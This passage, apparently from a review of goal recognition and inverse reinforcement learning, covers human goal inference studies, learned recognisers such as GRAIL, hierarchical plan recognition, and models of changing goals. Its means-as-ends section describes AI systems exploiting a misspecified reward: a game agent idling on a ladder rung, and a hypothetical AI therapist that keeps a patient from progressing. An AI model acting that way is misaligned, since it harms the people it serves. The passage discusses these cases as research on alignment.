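The extra detail didn't always help, and Boltzmann noise seems to be good enough when mistakes are brief. For slips of the hand in the maze, models with only random errors fitted people's judgements slightly better than the more detailed ones. The Boltzmann model also did well on the short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the actor only had to undo one or two moves, which looks much like a slip.

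After the last two runs, the researchers asked participants whether the actor had made a mistake. When the actor had, 81% noticed in the maze task and 70% in the block task. But people correctly identified slips of the hand in the block task only 20% of the time, even though they could work out what the actor wanted.

### Do people expect others to be efficient?

How people infer goals matters if SIPS and its extension imitate human judgement. Cost-based recognition and Boltzmann models both rely on the *rationality principle*, the assumption that people choose efficient means to their goals. Several experiments have tested whether human observers rely on it too.

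*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) reanalyses a study by Berkovitz and Parush, in which 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects and pressed a key as soon as they knew which. Each person saw 14 paths, from straight lines to wide curves. People were quickest on whichever path stayed farthest from the other object. For one object that was the straight line, but for the other it was the most roundabout path. If efficiency were the main clue, the straight path should have been easiest for both. People were slowest on paths that began like a path to the other object.

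Three cost-based recognisers, including Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, reached their decisions at the same points in a simulation of this task. Their timing explained 39% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 69% for a hybrid method. The hybrid first checks whether the movement matches a stored path. If it doesn't, the method scores the efficiency of a whole route in which the arm joins the nearest stored path. The reason for the better fit may be that participants had learned the curved paths during the experiment and were comparing new movements with them, much as a recogniser with a plan library would.

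That is plausible, but the evidence is 14 paths in one task. People may have waited until the arm was clear of the other object, which could produce a similar pattern without any library.

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, tested how people infer goals that can't be reached. In their example, a security guard who sees someone stop for a long time in front of a locked door may well infer that the person wants to get into the room, while someone who walks straight past is probably going to the lounge. The experiment used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The 95 participants included in the analysis first attempted puzzles themselves, some of them impossible, and then judged which of two targets another player was aiming for.

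Before the player moved, people slightly favoured targets that the player could reach. A simple rule predicted these first guesses with a correlation of 0.91. It scores each target's difficulty as the length of its shortest solution plus 5, then gives each target a prior probability in proportion to the *other* target's score. If one target takes 5 moves and the other 15, the scores are 10 and 20, and the easier target gets two thirds of the probability. The rule treats an impossible target as a very hard one.

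The player's moves affected confidence far more than this prior did. In puzzles where the first real choice showed the player's direction, average confidence in the reachable target started at 56%. It rose to 81% when the player moved towards that target and fell to 24% when the player moved towards the unreachable one. The cost-based method always ranks a reachable target above an unreachable one, so it would get the second case wrong.

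Pauses had a smaller effect. When one target was much easier than the other, people gave the easier one a 69% chance before any move, 86% after a quick move and 75% after a slow one, so a slow move left the harder target somewhat more plausible than a quick one did. Using the pauses didn't improve the best model's overall fit, though.

That model combined the simple prior with a planner that looks only part of the way ahead, and it fitted people's judgements much better than full planning did. When the participants played the impossible puzzles themselves, they made about 15 moves on average before giving up, so most of them had started moving without a complete plan. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their participants assumed other players did the same.

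### Habits are harder to see

Habits are a kind of inefficiency that people seem to underestimate. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic experiment on how habits differ from plans. Rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing the lever, but extensively trained rats kept pressing it even though they no longer wanted the food. An IRL program applied to the second group's behaviour would infer that they still liked the food.

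Gershman and colleagues tested whether observers allow for habit by showing 264 people a map and a commuter who always took the shortest way home. Then a shortcut opened. Of the people who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the commuter would take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. People therefore expected repetition to produce some habit, but not much. In a study of people navigating virtual mazes, by contrast, most participants overlooked half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions.

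The comparison is loose, because a shortcut is easier to notice on a map than from inside a maze. But the reluctance persisted in a second experiment, in which the researchers told 51 people that the commuter might have formed a habit. Even after 20 trips, on average they put the chance that he would stick to the old route below 50%, and with more trips the average levelled off at around 50%.

This is a reason not to treat agreement with human observers as the final test of a goal recogniser. A program that matched these participants perfectly would overestimate how much people plan when they act out of habit.

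### Learning how a particular person behaves

GRAIL, the goal recogniser from Elhadad and colleagues, learns people's habits from examples. They describe a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Going east then north to the store is as quick as going north then east, but this person always goes north first because that way leads through a park. If the person sets off east, an ordinary recogniser can't tell which destination is the goal, because the step is efficient for both, but someone who knew the person's habit would guess the workplace.

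Changing β doesn't help, because the two routes to the store are equally good and therefore equally likely at every value of β. It does help to know how often this person starts by going east for each destination. If they do so on half of their trips to work but only one in twenty of their trips to the store, a first step east multiplies the odds that they are going to work rather than the store by ten.

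GRAIL collects past runs for each candidate goal and trains one policy per goal to imitate them. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, learns which action the actor took in each state. A second version trains the policy against another network that tries to tell its behaviour from the real thing, and a third uses IRL to learn a reward function as well. When a new run arrives, the program scores it against every policy:

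score(G) = −(average squared difference between the actions taken and the actions that G's policy predicts)

The method picks the goal with the highest score. It is fast because it requires no planning, but the scores only rank the goals and aren't probabilities.

Elhadad and colleagues built a version of the park example on a 9 by 9 grid with two goals. The usual measure of success here is the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's answers that are right with the share of true goals it finds, and is 1 when there are no errors. After seeing 20 to 40% of each run, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1. The baseline, Amado and colleagues' trial-and-error recogniser, scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about the same as guessing. The test was easy for GRAIL because the simulated walker followed its habit every time. It confirms that the method can use a habit, but it didn't test habits that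 people sometimes break, such as when someone skips the park because of rain.

The second test used clumsy actors, which turned left and right on the spot before every move. Elhadad and colleagues put the gain over the baseline at roughly 0.1 to 0.3. These are the F1 scores with 30% of each run visible:

| Candidate goals | Baseline | GRAIL, behavioural cloning | GRAIL, adversarial imitation | GRAIL, IRL |
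|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GRAIL's advantage was smaller or absent in easier conditions. With two goals and only a tenth of the run visible, the baseline scored 0.83 and the best version of GRAIL 0.80. The baseline also won with two or four goals when the actors took the shortest paths, as expected of a method that assumes good behaviour. Each figure is an average of only ten recognition tasks, and results varied a lot between tasks.

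The other domain was a simulated robot arm with four targets. The program received only 2% of each movement, and the gain over a different baseline, DRACO, reached about 0.4 when the movements were noisy. DRACO also learns a policy for each goal by trial and error, but compares behaviour with that policy in a way that suits continuous movement.

Behavioural cloning needed only seven example runs per goal on the grid and 150 for the arm. Training took about 5 seconds per goal on the grid, compared with 300 for the baseline. But none of these tests involved people, there were never more than six goals, and the environment never changed. A policy learned by imitation can fail when the environment changes, like the copied policy in the corridor that predicted a step into the new wall. If the council closes the park, GRAIL has no basis for predicting which way the walker will go until it is trained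 on new examples.

### Behaviour as a sign of a goal

GRAIL still requires examples of people pursuing each goal on the list. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the behaviour must be an attempt to reach the goal. Someone who points at a cup, for example, is showing that they want it, not making an inefficient attempt to pick it up. A program can learn what such signs mean from examples labelled with what the person wanted, just as it can learn to label photographs from ones that are already labelled.

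Each training task gives the program some behaviour and a set of states with their true rewards. One neural network summarises the behaviour, and another uses that summary to predict the reward in a given state. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and true rewards. Nothing in the program represents how people plan or what counts as a mistake.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each one is given the behaviour. Acting on that average gives the best expected result. Suppose half of the people who wave vaguely between two cups want the left one and half want the right. The program will learn to value each cup at a half, which reflects the ambiguity correctly but can't remove it. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same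 source as the training examples.

In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target. The demonstrations showed only reaching towards the target, not picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, against 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Programs that imitated the gestures made no progress. This is unsurprising because copying a gesture doesn't move the object, and these programs had none of the labelled practice tasks.

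The method also handled demonstrations that were wrong in a consistent way, such as an arm that always reached for the mirror image of the target. Random errors reduced its performance more because they destroy information, whereas the program can undo a consistent error once it has learned the rule.

This approach needs a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 practice tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with demonstrations in which the arm circled a wrong position. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the robot closed half the distance in a simple reaching task and almost none in the pick-up task. The inferred reward could also be badly wrong in places that the labelled states didn't cover. A robot trained on it may head for a spot where that reward is high only because of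 the error.

### Assume the errors or learn them?

Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make, so inferring their goals requires other information. SIPS assumes a model, chosen by its designer, of how people plan and make mistakes, while GRAIL and Supervised Reward Inference learn from examples labelled with each actor's goal.

A model of human error that designers specify in advance needs no labelled data and carries over to new places. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), for example, can handle a new maze because it computes new plans for it. But it only accounts for the errors its designers anticipated. If a walker habitually goes through a park when another route is just as short, SIPS would miss the habit because its planner treats the two routes as equal. A model learned from the walker's past behaviour picks up the habit without anyone having anticipated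 it, but may fail when the person, the place or the kind of mistake is new.

Schwarzer and colleagues cite several projects that compromise by assuming a general form for people's behaviour and using tasks with known rewards only to set its details, such as β or a person's mistaken beliefs about how their actions work. In 2019, Shah and colleagues went further by training a network to predict behaviour from rewards, then working backwards from new behaviour to the reward. On the small grids Shah's team designed for this work, Supervised Reward Inference did at least as well as their method for every kind of biased actor when trained on 5,000 labelled examples. With far fewer examples, some built-in knowledge of planning would probably help.

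The labels are the harder problem outside a simulator. Researchers can give people a goal and record what they do, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did with five volunteers, but someone following instructions may not behave as they would at home. An observer could also wait to see where the walker ends up. If it's the grocery store, the program can label the whole walk "grocery store", and a few weeks of walks would give it as many examples as GRAIL needed on the grid.

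Labelling runs by their outcome works for errands, most of which succeed, but it works badly for failures. The actor who wasted the key never reached the blue gem, so a program using this method would discard the run or label it with whatever the actor settled for afterwards. Its training data would then contain hardly any failed plans, although people are most likely to need help when their plans fail.

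## What does a person's plan reveal about their values?

Knowing that a walker is heading to the grocery store is enough to predict their next turn, but not to explain why they are going. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows why the reason matters, using an example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she simply enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she prefers the taste of ice cream but eats vegetables for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

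Eating vegetables is an *end* for Alice if she wants to do it for its own sake because she enjoys them, and a *means* if she wants to do it only for her health. In the second case, her plan connects eating vegetables to her health. A reward function can't represent that connection because it only assigns scores.

Suppose Alice's reward function gives 10 for being healthy and −1 for eating vegetables. A planner that knows how vegetables affect health will still choose them, and anyone who checks its reasoning can see that they are a means to health. But an observer who sees only Alice's choice has to infer the reward function, and a reward of 5 for eating vegetables explains that choice just as well. Seeing more of the same behaviour can't resolve the ambiguity. If the observer's model of the world doesn't include health, the observer can only attribute the reward to the vegetables.

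### Rewarding the queue instead of the concert

Marklund and colleagues use a model with only three states to prove that mistaking a means for an end can lead to the worst possible result. In a story version of their model, a machine arranges the days of someone who loves concerts. An ordinary day has a reward of 0. About once every 100 days there is a chance to queue for tickets, which takes a day and has a reward of −1. The concert is the next day and has a reward of 100, and then ordinary days resume. The machine can also keep the person in the queue indefinitely.

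Going to every concert gives a reward of 99 every 102 days, or about 0.97 a day. Suppose the machine has wrongly learned a reward of 5 for queueing, because the person always chose to queue. It then calculates that going to concerts gives 105 every 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while staying in the queue gives 5 a day. It therefore keeps the person in the queue forever, where the true reward is −1 a day.

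A much smaller error would have the same effect. Queueing has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the concert. If the machine learns a blend of reward and value, the person ends up stuck in the queue once value makes up just over 2% of the blend. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards moving closer to the concert and gives nothing extra for staying put.

Marklund and colleagues argue that common ways of learning rewards make this mistake. In one, people choose between short clips of behaviour, and the program assumes that they compare only the rewards within each clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip, so if each clip shows a single step, the program learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In a 2018 experiment that the paper cites, a program playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder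 on its way to a key. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the reward it had learned was high there.

The hypothetical example of an AI therapist is more worrying. Patients with obsessive compulsive disorder learn to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI therapist that had learned to reward the short attempts might never move on to longer ones, since a cured patient would stop coming. The proof covers only the three-state model, but the same could happen wherever the means is easy to repeat and the end is hard to repeat. IRL methods that model planning are less vulnerable because they account for people doing something unpleasant now for a reward later, but they still need a model that includes the later reward.

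### A small cooking hierarchy

Hierarchical plan recognition represents the connection between a step and its purpose directly. Kautz uses a cooking example with two kinds of link. Making spaghetti is a *kind of* making noodles, while making noodles is *part of* making a pasta dish. Only the "part of" links connect means to ends. The dishes are:

| Dish | Parts |
|---|---|
| Spaghetti marinara | Make spaghetti, make marinara sauce, boil the noodles |
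| Spaghetti pesto | Make spaghetti, make pesto, boil the noodles |
| Fettuccine Alfredo | Make fettuccine, make Alfredo sauce, boil the noodles |
| Chicken marinara | Make marinara sauce, among other steps |

The first three are kinds of pasta dish, and all four are kinds of meal. Suppose the observer knows the cook has no cream and so can't make Alfredo sauce.

1. The observer learns that the cook is making noodles of some kind. Noodles are only ever part of a pasta dish, so the cook must be making one, and the observer can predict that the cook will boil them.
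2. Without cream, the cook can't be making fettuccine Alfredo. Both of the other pasta dishes use spaghetti, so the noodles must be spaghetti.
3. The cook makes marinara sauce, which could be for spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara.
4. Spaghetti marinara is the only single dish that explains both the noodles and the sauce, so Kautz's rule of using the fewest plans selects it.

The observer now knows that the sauce is for the pasta and the pasta is for a meal. If the tomatoes are mouldy, a helper that knows this could suggest pesto. A helper that had only learned a high reward for making marinara sauce might go out for more tomatoes.

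The hierarchy ends at what Kautz calls *End events*, actions that aren't part of anything larger. In this kitchen, they are preparing a meal and washing dishes. The designer has to choose the End events, and Kautz concedes that this may be difficult in general and that "stay alive" may be the only real one. An observer using the hierarchy can therefore infer that the sauce is for a meal, but not why the person is preparing the meal.

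The plan also doesn't show whether the cook enjoys any of the steps. Someone who loves making pasta by hand would look the same as someone who finds it a chore. Offering the cook dried spaghetti would help tell them apart, although a cook who refused it might just think fresh pasta tastes better.

### An unexpected pudding

Kautz's observer could only recognise plans built from stored recipes. *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) combined a hierarchy of tasks with planning software. A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) uses rules called methods to break large tasks into smaller ones, as a plan library does, and describes basic actions as a planner does. The candidate goals are the tasks at the top. The planner searches for any goal that it can break down into a plan containing the observed actions, so it needs only one run rather than one per goal.

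One method was tested on a simulated kitchen in which cooks combined 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts into more than 1,000 different meals. When a cook has made a starter and a main dish, an observer can't tell from those actions whether the cook will go on to make dessert, but the method still returns a single answer.

Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, gave the competing goals probabilities. In their model, the actor chooses a method for each task, with cheaper methods more likely, then picks at random among the steps that are possible at each point. The observer doesn't know how far through the plan the actor has got. To score a goal, the program compares the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan overall. This is how often each method found the right meal:

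| Share of actions seen | New method, first choice | New method, top three | Older method, only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 19.8% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 71.8% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 97.4% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 96.3% | 91.5% |

The new method's first choice was better than the older method's guess early on and worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later losses to the simulated cooks, which kept costs low, as the older method assumes. The top-three column isn't a like-for-like comparison because the older method had only one guess, but a helper could use three good possibilities to decide what to ask.

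Zhang and colleagues also added a stray action to a plan for spaghetti carbonara. When the cook put milk in another pan, the older method inferred that the cook was making vanilla pudding as well. When the cook put spaghetti in a third pan, the method produced no explanation. A recogniser that assumes every action has a purpose will sometimes infer a purpose that doesn't exist, and a value learner built on it would attribute to people desires they don't have. The new framework can treat the milk as irrelevant and only lower the probability of carbonara. The researchers had no planner that could insert stray actions, so they proved this in theory without testing it.

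### When a routine looks like a preference

People often choose between familiar routines without considering every possible action. Someone crossing a city may think only of walking or taking a taxi, although borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an IRL program could then infer that the person likes sitting in taxis, because it assumes the person considered the bicycle and turned it down.

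Their program allows for *options*, which are routines that run for several steps. The person chooses between options and single actions with Boltzmann rationality. The observer sees only the individual steps, so it adds up the probabilities of every way of dividing them into options and single actions.

Cundy and Filan tested this on a simulated taxi driver in a 5 by 5 grid. Each move carried a penalty of 1, except that up to five cells had no penalty for entering, perhaps because they had little traffic or the driver liked them. The observer had to work out which cells these were. The driver knew routes to places near the pick-up points and sometimes went slightly out of the way to use them, like someone who finds an address by first driving to their office. After five trips, ordinary Bayesian IRL assigned the true reward function a probability of less than 3%. The hierarchical version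 assigned it 55%, even though it also had to infer which routes the driver knew.

More data made the ordinary method worse. Each extra trip lowered the probability it assigned to the true reward function, presumably because it treated every detour as evidence of what the driver liked.

The simulated driver planned exactly as the hierarchical program assumed, so the gain for real people is likely to be smaller. Cundy and Filan also tested the program on records of Wikispeedia, a game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. The program had to pick the player's target from two articles that were equally far away. Adding routines for reaching common pages such as "United States" and "Europe" raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is slow because the number of ways to divide a path into routines can grow exponentially.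 Cundy and Filan left out games of more than 20 steps partly for this reason.

### Inferring one value from another

These methods learn from what people do, but people value far more than they get a chance to show. A learner therefore has to predict most of a person's values from a small sample, which De Font-Reaulx, who gave the example of the scorpion in the bedroom, calls the *value generalisation problem*. Spotify can use data on other listeners to predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like. That approach is less reliable for highly personal situations, and there is no such data on new technologies or unprecedented catastrophes. An AI system that can affect more of the world needs to predict more of these unseen values correctly.

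De Font-Reaulx points out that people easily predict what others want, even strangers. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things that almost everyone values, such as their health. He proposes that machines could reason in the same way, using the values they have already inferred to infer others they have never seen the person act on.

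His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much she values it, can include both being vaccinated and not having flu. It can't represent that she values the first because of the second. De Font-Reaulx suggests a formula that does:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, and r(o) is how much they value it for its own sake. The sum covers every other outcome x that o affects. Impact is the expected value if o happens minus the expected value if it doesn't, calculated from the person's beliefs.

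Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, so it improves her expected value from −10 to −4 and is worth 6 to her. If she thought she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her. An observer that knows how she feels about flu can also predict how much she would value things she has never come across. For example, a new nasal spray that she expected to cut her risk to 1% would be worth 9.

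The calculation only works if the observer knows what Miriam believes. If her neighbour thinks the vaccine does nothing, he has no reason to take it however much he dreads flu, so his refusal reveals nothing about how much he wants to avoid flu. If he thinks it works, his refusal suggests that he doesn't mind flu much or that he dislikes something about the vaccine. Beliefs can also be wrong. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they think it is harmless.

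One step can also serve several goals. Miriam may have had the vaccine to avoid being ill, or to avoid infecting her elderly father. If she catches a cold, only the second reason would lead her to put off visiting him. An observer that settled on the wrong reason would also be wrong about any values it inferred from that reason.

The formula also takes r(o) as given. De Font-Reaulx quotes the philosopher David Hume on a man who exercises for his health and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, the man can't give a reason. An observer can trace his reasons back to his hatred of pain, but the formula doesn't explain where that hatred comes from or how it compares with other things he cares about.

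This limits how far the argument applies. The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone shares the value behind it. But De Font-Reaulx's list of things people care about includes Liverpool scoring, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and most fans seem to want a Liverpool goal for its own sake. The more ends like this people have, the more an observer has to learn separately. Knowing how means depend on ends should still save the observer a lot of work, but the paper doesn't test how much.

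### Plans that outlast the record

A plan may also take much longer than the period an observer can see. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans point out that companies usually have short snapshots of many people, and less often have long records of one person. If two people do different things on the same day, they may have different aims or be at different stages of the same plan. Companies such as Google and Facebook do have data on the same people over long periods, but mostly on what they do online. A student may read course notes online most days, then sit an exam in person and get an internship because of the result. The data would include the reading but probably not the exam or the internship, so an observer might conclude that the student reads course notes for fun.

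A complete record may not be enough either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program built on the assumption that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that models the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors would bring it below 99%. Choosing the program with the better predictions would then mean choosing the wrong account of what the person wants. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the chosen program would predict that the person carries on with the boring task.

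One could reply that a person's purpose shows in the details of what they do. Someone studying for an exam looks up what they got wrong, while someone reading for fun probably skips the dull chapters. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable but give a counterexample from language research. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models with trees built in. Today's language models also lack built-in trees and handle grammar very well, which suggests that a program can learn hidden structure from prediction alone if it has enough data. That wouldn't help with the student, because the exam isn't in the data.

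An observer can also underestimate how much a person cares about a goal because they haven't started on it. In another of their examples, a woman has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, an IRL model that assumed rational choices with some random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to that.

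### From the shop to the family

Suppose a father walks to a shop, buys flour and candles, and bakes a cake for his daughter's birthday. Goal recognition can identify the shop as his destination from his first few turns, and a hierarchical recogniser with the right plan library can connect the shopping to a birthday cake. Inferring that he cares about his daughter is harder, partly because she may not appear in any of his actions.

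A plan may not reveal whom it is meant to benefit. Höller and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulation of emergency services, where one goal was to provide a particular person with heat. The plan was to supply electricity to that person's location and turn on the heating, but none of the actions specified the person. If two people were in the same place, no recogniser could have determined which of them the heating was for. Much of what people do for their families is similarly ambiguous, since cooking and earning money involve the same steps whoever benefits.

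An observer who knows whom the cake is for may still not know whether the father is baking out of love, out of duty or because his parents are coming to tea. To separate these motives, the observer would need to see him in situations where they would lead him to act differently, such as when nobody else will know whether he made an effort. Even behaviour that persists across situations may not reflect a person's values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. A program could predict his smoking in almost any circumstances, but he may be addicted and place no value on it. People recognise this because they know what addiction is like, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that such knowledge would fit easily into an IRL model.

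Caring about a family also isn't a goal that someone can complete. The week after the birthday, the father may drive his daughter to hospital or refuse to do her homework for her. These actions share no steps with baking a cake, and no list of recipes would group them together. To connect them, an observer would need to represent the father's lasting concern for his daughter, which produces new goals as her circumstances change, and his beliefs about what is good for her.

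## How can an observer follow goals that change?

Most of the methods so far assume that an actor has one goal from the first observed action to the last. That works for a short walk, but over a day goals change. The father has finished with the shop by the time he starts baking, and by evening he may just want to rest. An observer that follows him all day has to notice when his goal changes, without mistaking every stumble or poorly planned detour for a new goal.

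Suppose an actor is heading for either A or B. Each step has an 80% chance of pointing towards the real goal and otherwise points towards the other one. The actor takes five steps towards A and then two towards B. If the goal can't change, each step towards A multiplies the odds of A by 4, and each step towards B divides them by 4. The odds end up at 4³, or 64 to 1, so the observer still gives A a probability of 98%.

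The order of the steps does not affect this calculation. A second actor who took two steps towards B and then five towards A would also have a 98% probability of heading for A, although this actor is plainly on the way there and the first has probably turned round. The first actor would need to take three more steps towards B just to bring the odds back to even.

### Predict, then update

An observer that allows for changes does two calculations per step. Let p be the probability of A so far and h the chance that the goal switches between one step and the next. The observer first predicts how likely A is to be the goal now:

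q = (1 − h) × p + h × (1 − p)

It then updates this prediction with the new step, using Bayes' rule:

new p = q × P(step | A) / [q × P(step | A) + (1 − q) × P(step | B)]

With h = 0.1, five steps towards A bring the probability of A to 96%. The next prediction lowers it to 87%, because the actor may have switched goals, and the first step towards B lowers it to 63%. The second prediction lowers it to 60%, and the second step towards B lowers it to 27%, which leaves B at 73%.

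The prediction is what keeps the observer open to new evidence. However many steps the actor takes towards A, the probability never reaches 97%, so there is never a huge lead to overturn. The choice of h matters a great deal, though. This is the probability of A for several switching rates:

| Chance of a switch per step | After five steps towards A | After one step towards B | After two steps towards B |
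|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 62.8% | 27.5% |
| 30% | 88.3% | 32.0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

If the rate is too low, the observer is slow to notice a real change, and if it's too high, the observer forgets what earlier steps showed. At 50%, every prediction is even odds and only the latest step counts. In this example, the observer already favours whichever goal the latest step pointed to at any rate of 20% or more. An actor who never changed goals would still step the wrong way one time in five, and each time the observer would report a change of goal.

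The observer can also use later steps to revise its earlier estimates. With h = 0.1, once the observer has seen both steps towards B, the probability that A was the goal falls from 96% to 84% for step five and from 63% to 37% for step six. The goal therefore most likely changed right after step five.

### What people infer when an actor turns round

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. They compared four models with people's judgements:

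- In the fixed-goal model, the actor has one goal throughout, and any odd movement is noise.
- The changing-goal model adds a switching rate.
- In the subgoal model, the final goal stays the same but the actor may want to visit somewhere else first.
- The last-move model ignores everything except the latest step. It is the changing-goal model with the switching rate at its maximum.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot, which the researchers described as an alien, moving through a grid with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some animations the wall had a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

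When the alien walked round the wall instead of through the gap, people thought goal B unlikely, because the gap was the shortest way to B. If the next few steps suited A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The last-move model didn't reproduce this preference because it used only the latest move and ignored the detour. But if the alien then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability. Only the changing-goal model matched people in both cases.

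In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. The fixed-goal and subgoal models can't do this properly, because they give the same answer for every point on a path. In the third, 23 people watched an alien complete up to four journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The correlations between each model and people's answers were:

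| Experiment | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. Next journey | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The last-move model does surprisingly well in the first two experiments. In most of the first experiment's animations, the latest step and the whole path pointed to the same goal, so remembering the path gave an advantage in only a few trials.

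The changing-goal model fitted the first experiment best with β = 2.0 and a switching rate of 0.25. The second experiment was best fitted with β = 0.5 and a switching rate of 0.65, which describe a much more erratic actor. The researchers suggest that their instructions may have contributed, since they told the second group that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. People seem to adjust the switching rate to what they know about the actor, so there may be no single rate to copy from them.

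The changing-goal model went wrong in the third experiment, where some of the aliens went out of their way to pass through the same spot on every journey, wherever they started. The model treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes on the next journey. People inferred that the alien wanted to visit the spot and predicted another visit. They were more confident when the detour was long and when they had seen it from several starting places. Similarly, someone who walks a few blocks out of their way once may just be wandering, but if they detour past the same shop on the way home from both the office and the doctor's, they are probably stopping there.

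An observer therefore has to infer the kind of goal as well as the goal itself. Baker and colleagues calculated how well each model explained all the paths in an experiment together. The changing-goal model explained them best in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did in the third. In each case, the same model also best matched people's judgements. Because the researchers invented the aliens' paths, the experiments can show how well the models agree with human viewers, but not whether those viewers would have been right about a real person.

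### Several reward functions that take turns

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has the same difficulty. If someone walks to work every morning and home every evening, a program that fits one reward function to the whole record will infer that the person is mildly attracted to both places but keeps leaving them. Multi-intention IRL fits several reward functions and infers which one, called the *intention*, was active at each step.

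The methods differ mainly in how they let the active reward change. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) reviews three earlier ones, all used to study animals. Dynamic IRL (2022) treats the reward as a mixture of maps, such as one for water and one for home, whose weights drift smoothly over time. This suits a slowly growing thirst, but Sheng and colleagues cite evidence that mice switch abruptly between distinct strategies.

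The second method, HIQL, comes from *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023). It uses a fixed number of reward functions, and each has a constant chance of being replaced by another, like h in the calculation above. In this Markov model, an office worker is as likely to go for lunch in the first minute of work as in the fourth hour.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) introduced a third method, SWIRL, in which past decisions and surroundings affect both the rewards and the switching between them. SWIRL includes this history in the state, so the computation required grows quickly with the length of the history. In a maze with 127 places, including two places in each state produces 127², or 16,129, states.

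Changing rewards are also harder to identify than fixed ones, because the ambiguity about what someone wants can arise again at every moment. Shehab and colleagues developed a method that looks for the reward that changes least often. They tested it on simulated actors in a 5 by 5 grid. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the reward changed five times, at the same steps in every run. The method found all five changes when it learned from 8 million runs, but only about one when it learned from 200,000. It never reported more changes than there were, so too little data makes an actor's goals look more stable than they are.

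### How PRISM separates intentions

Sheng and colleagues' method, PRISM, uses a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its inputs so far. At every step, the network uses this summary to give each intention a weight, so nobody has to decide in advance how far back the relevant history goes.

The program faces a circular problem. It could easily fit a reward function for each intention if it knew which steps belonged to which, and it could easily sort the steps if it knew the reward functions. It begins with a guess at both and improves them in turn:

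1. For each recorded step, the program multiplies the network's weight for each intention by the Boltzmann probability of the action under that intention's reward function. It scales the results to add up to 1.
2. It trains the network to predict these shares from the history.
3. It refits each reward function to the whole record, counting each step in proportion to that intention's share of it.
4. It repeats the process until the answers settle.

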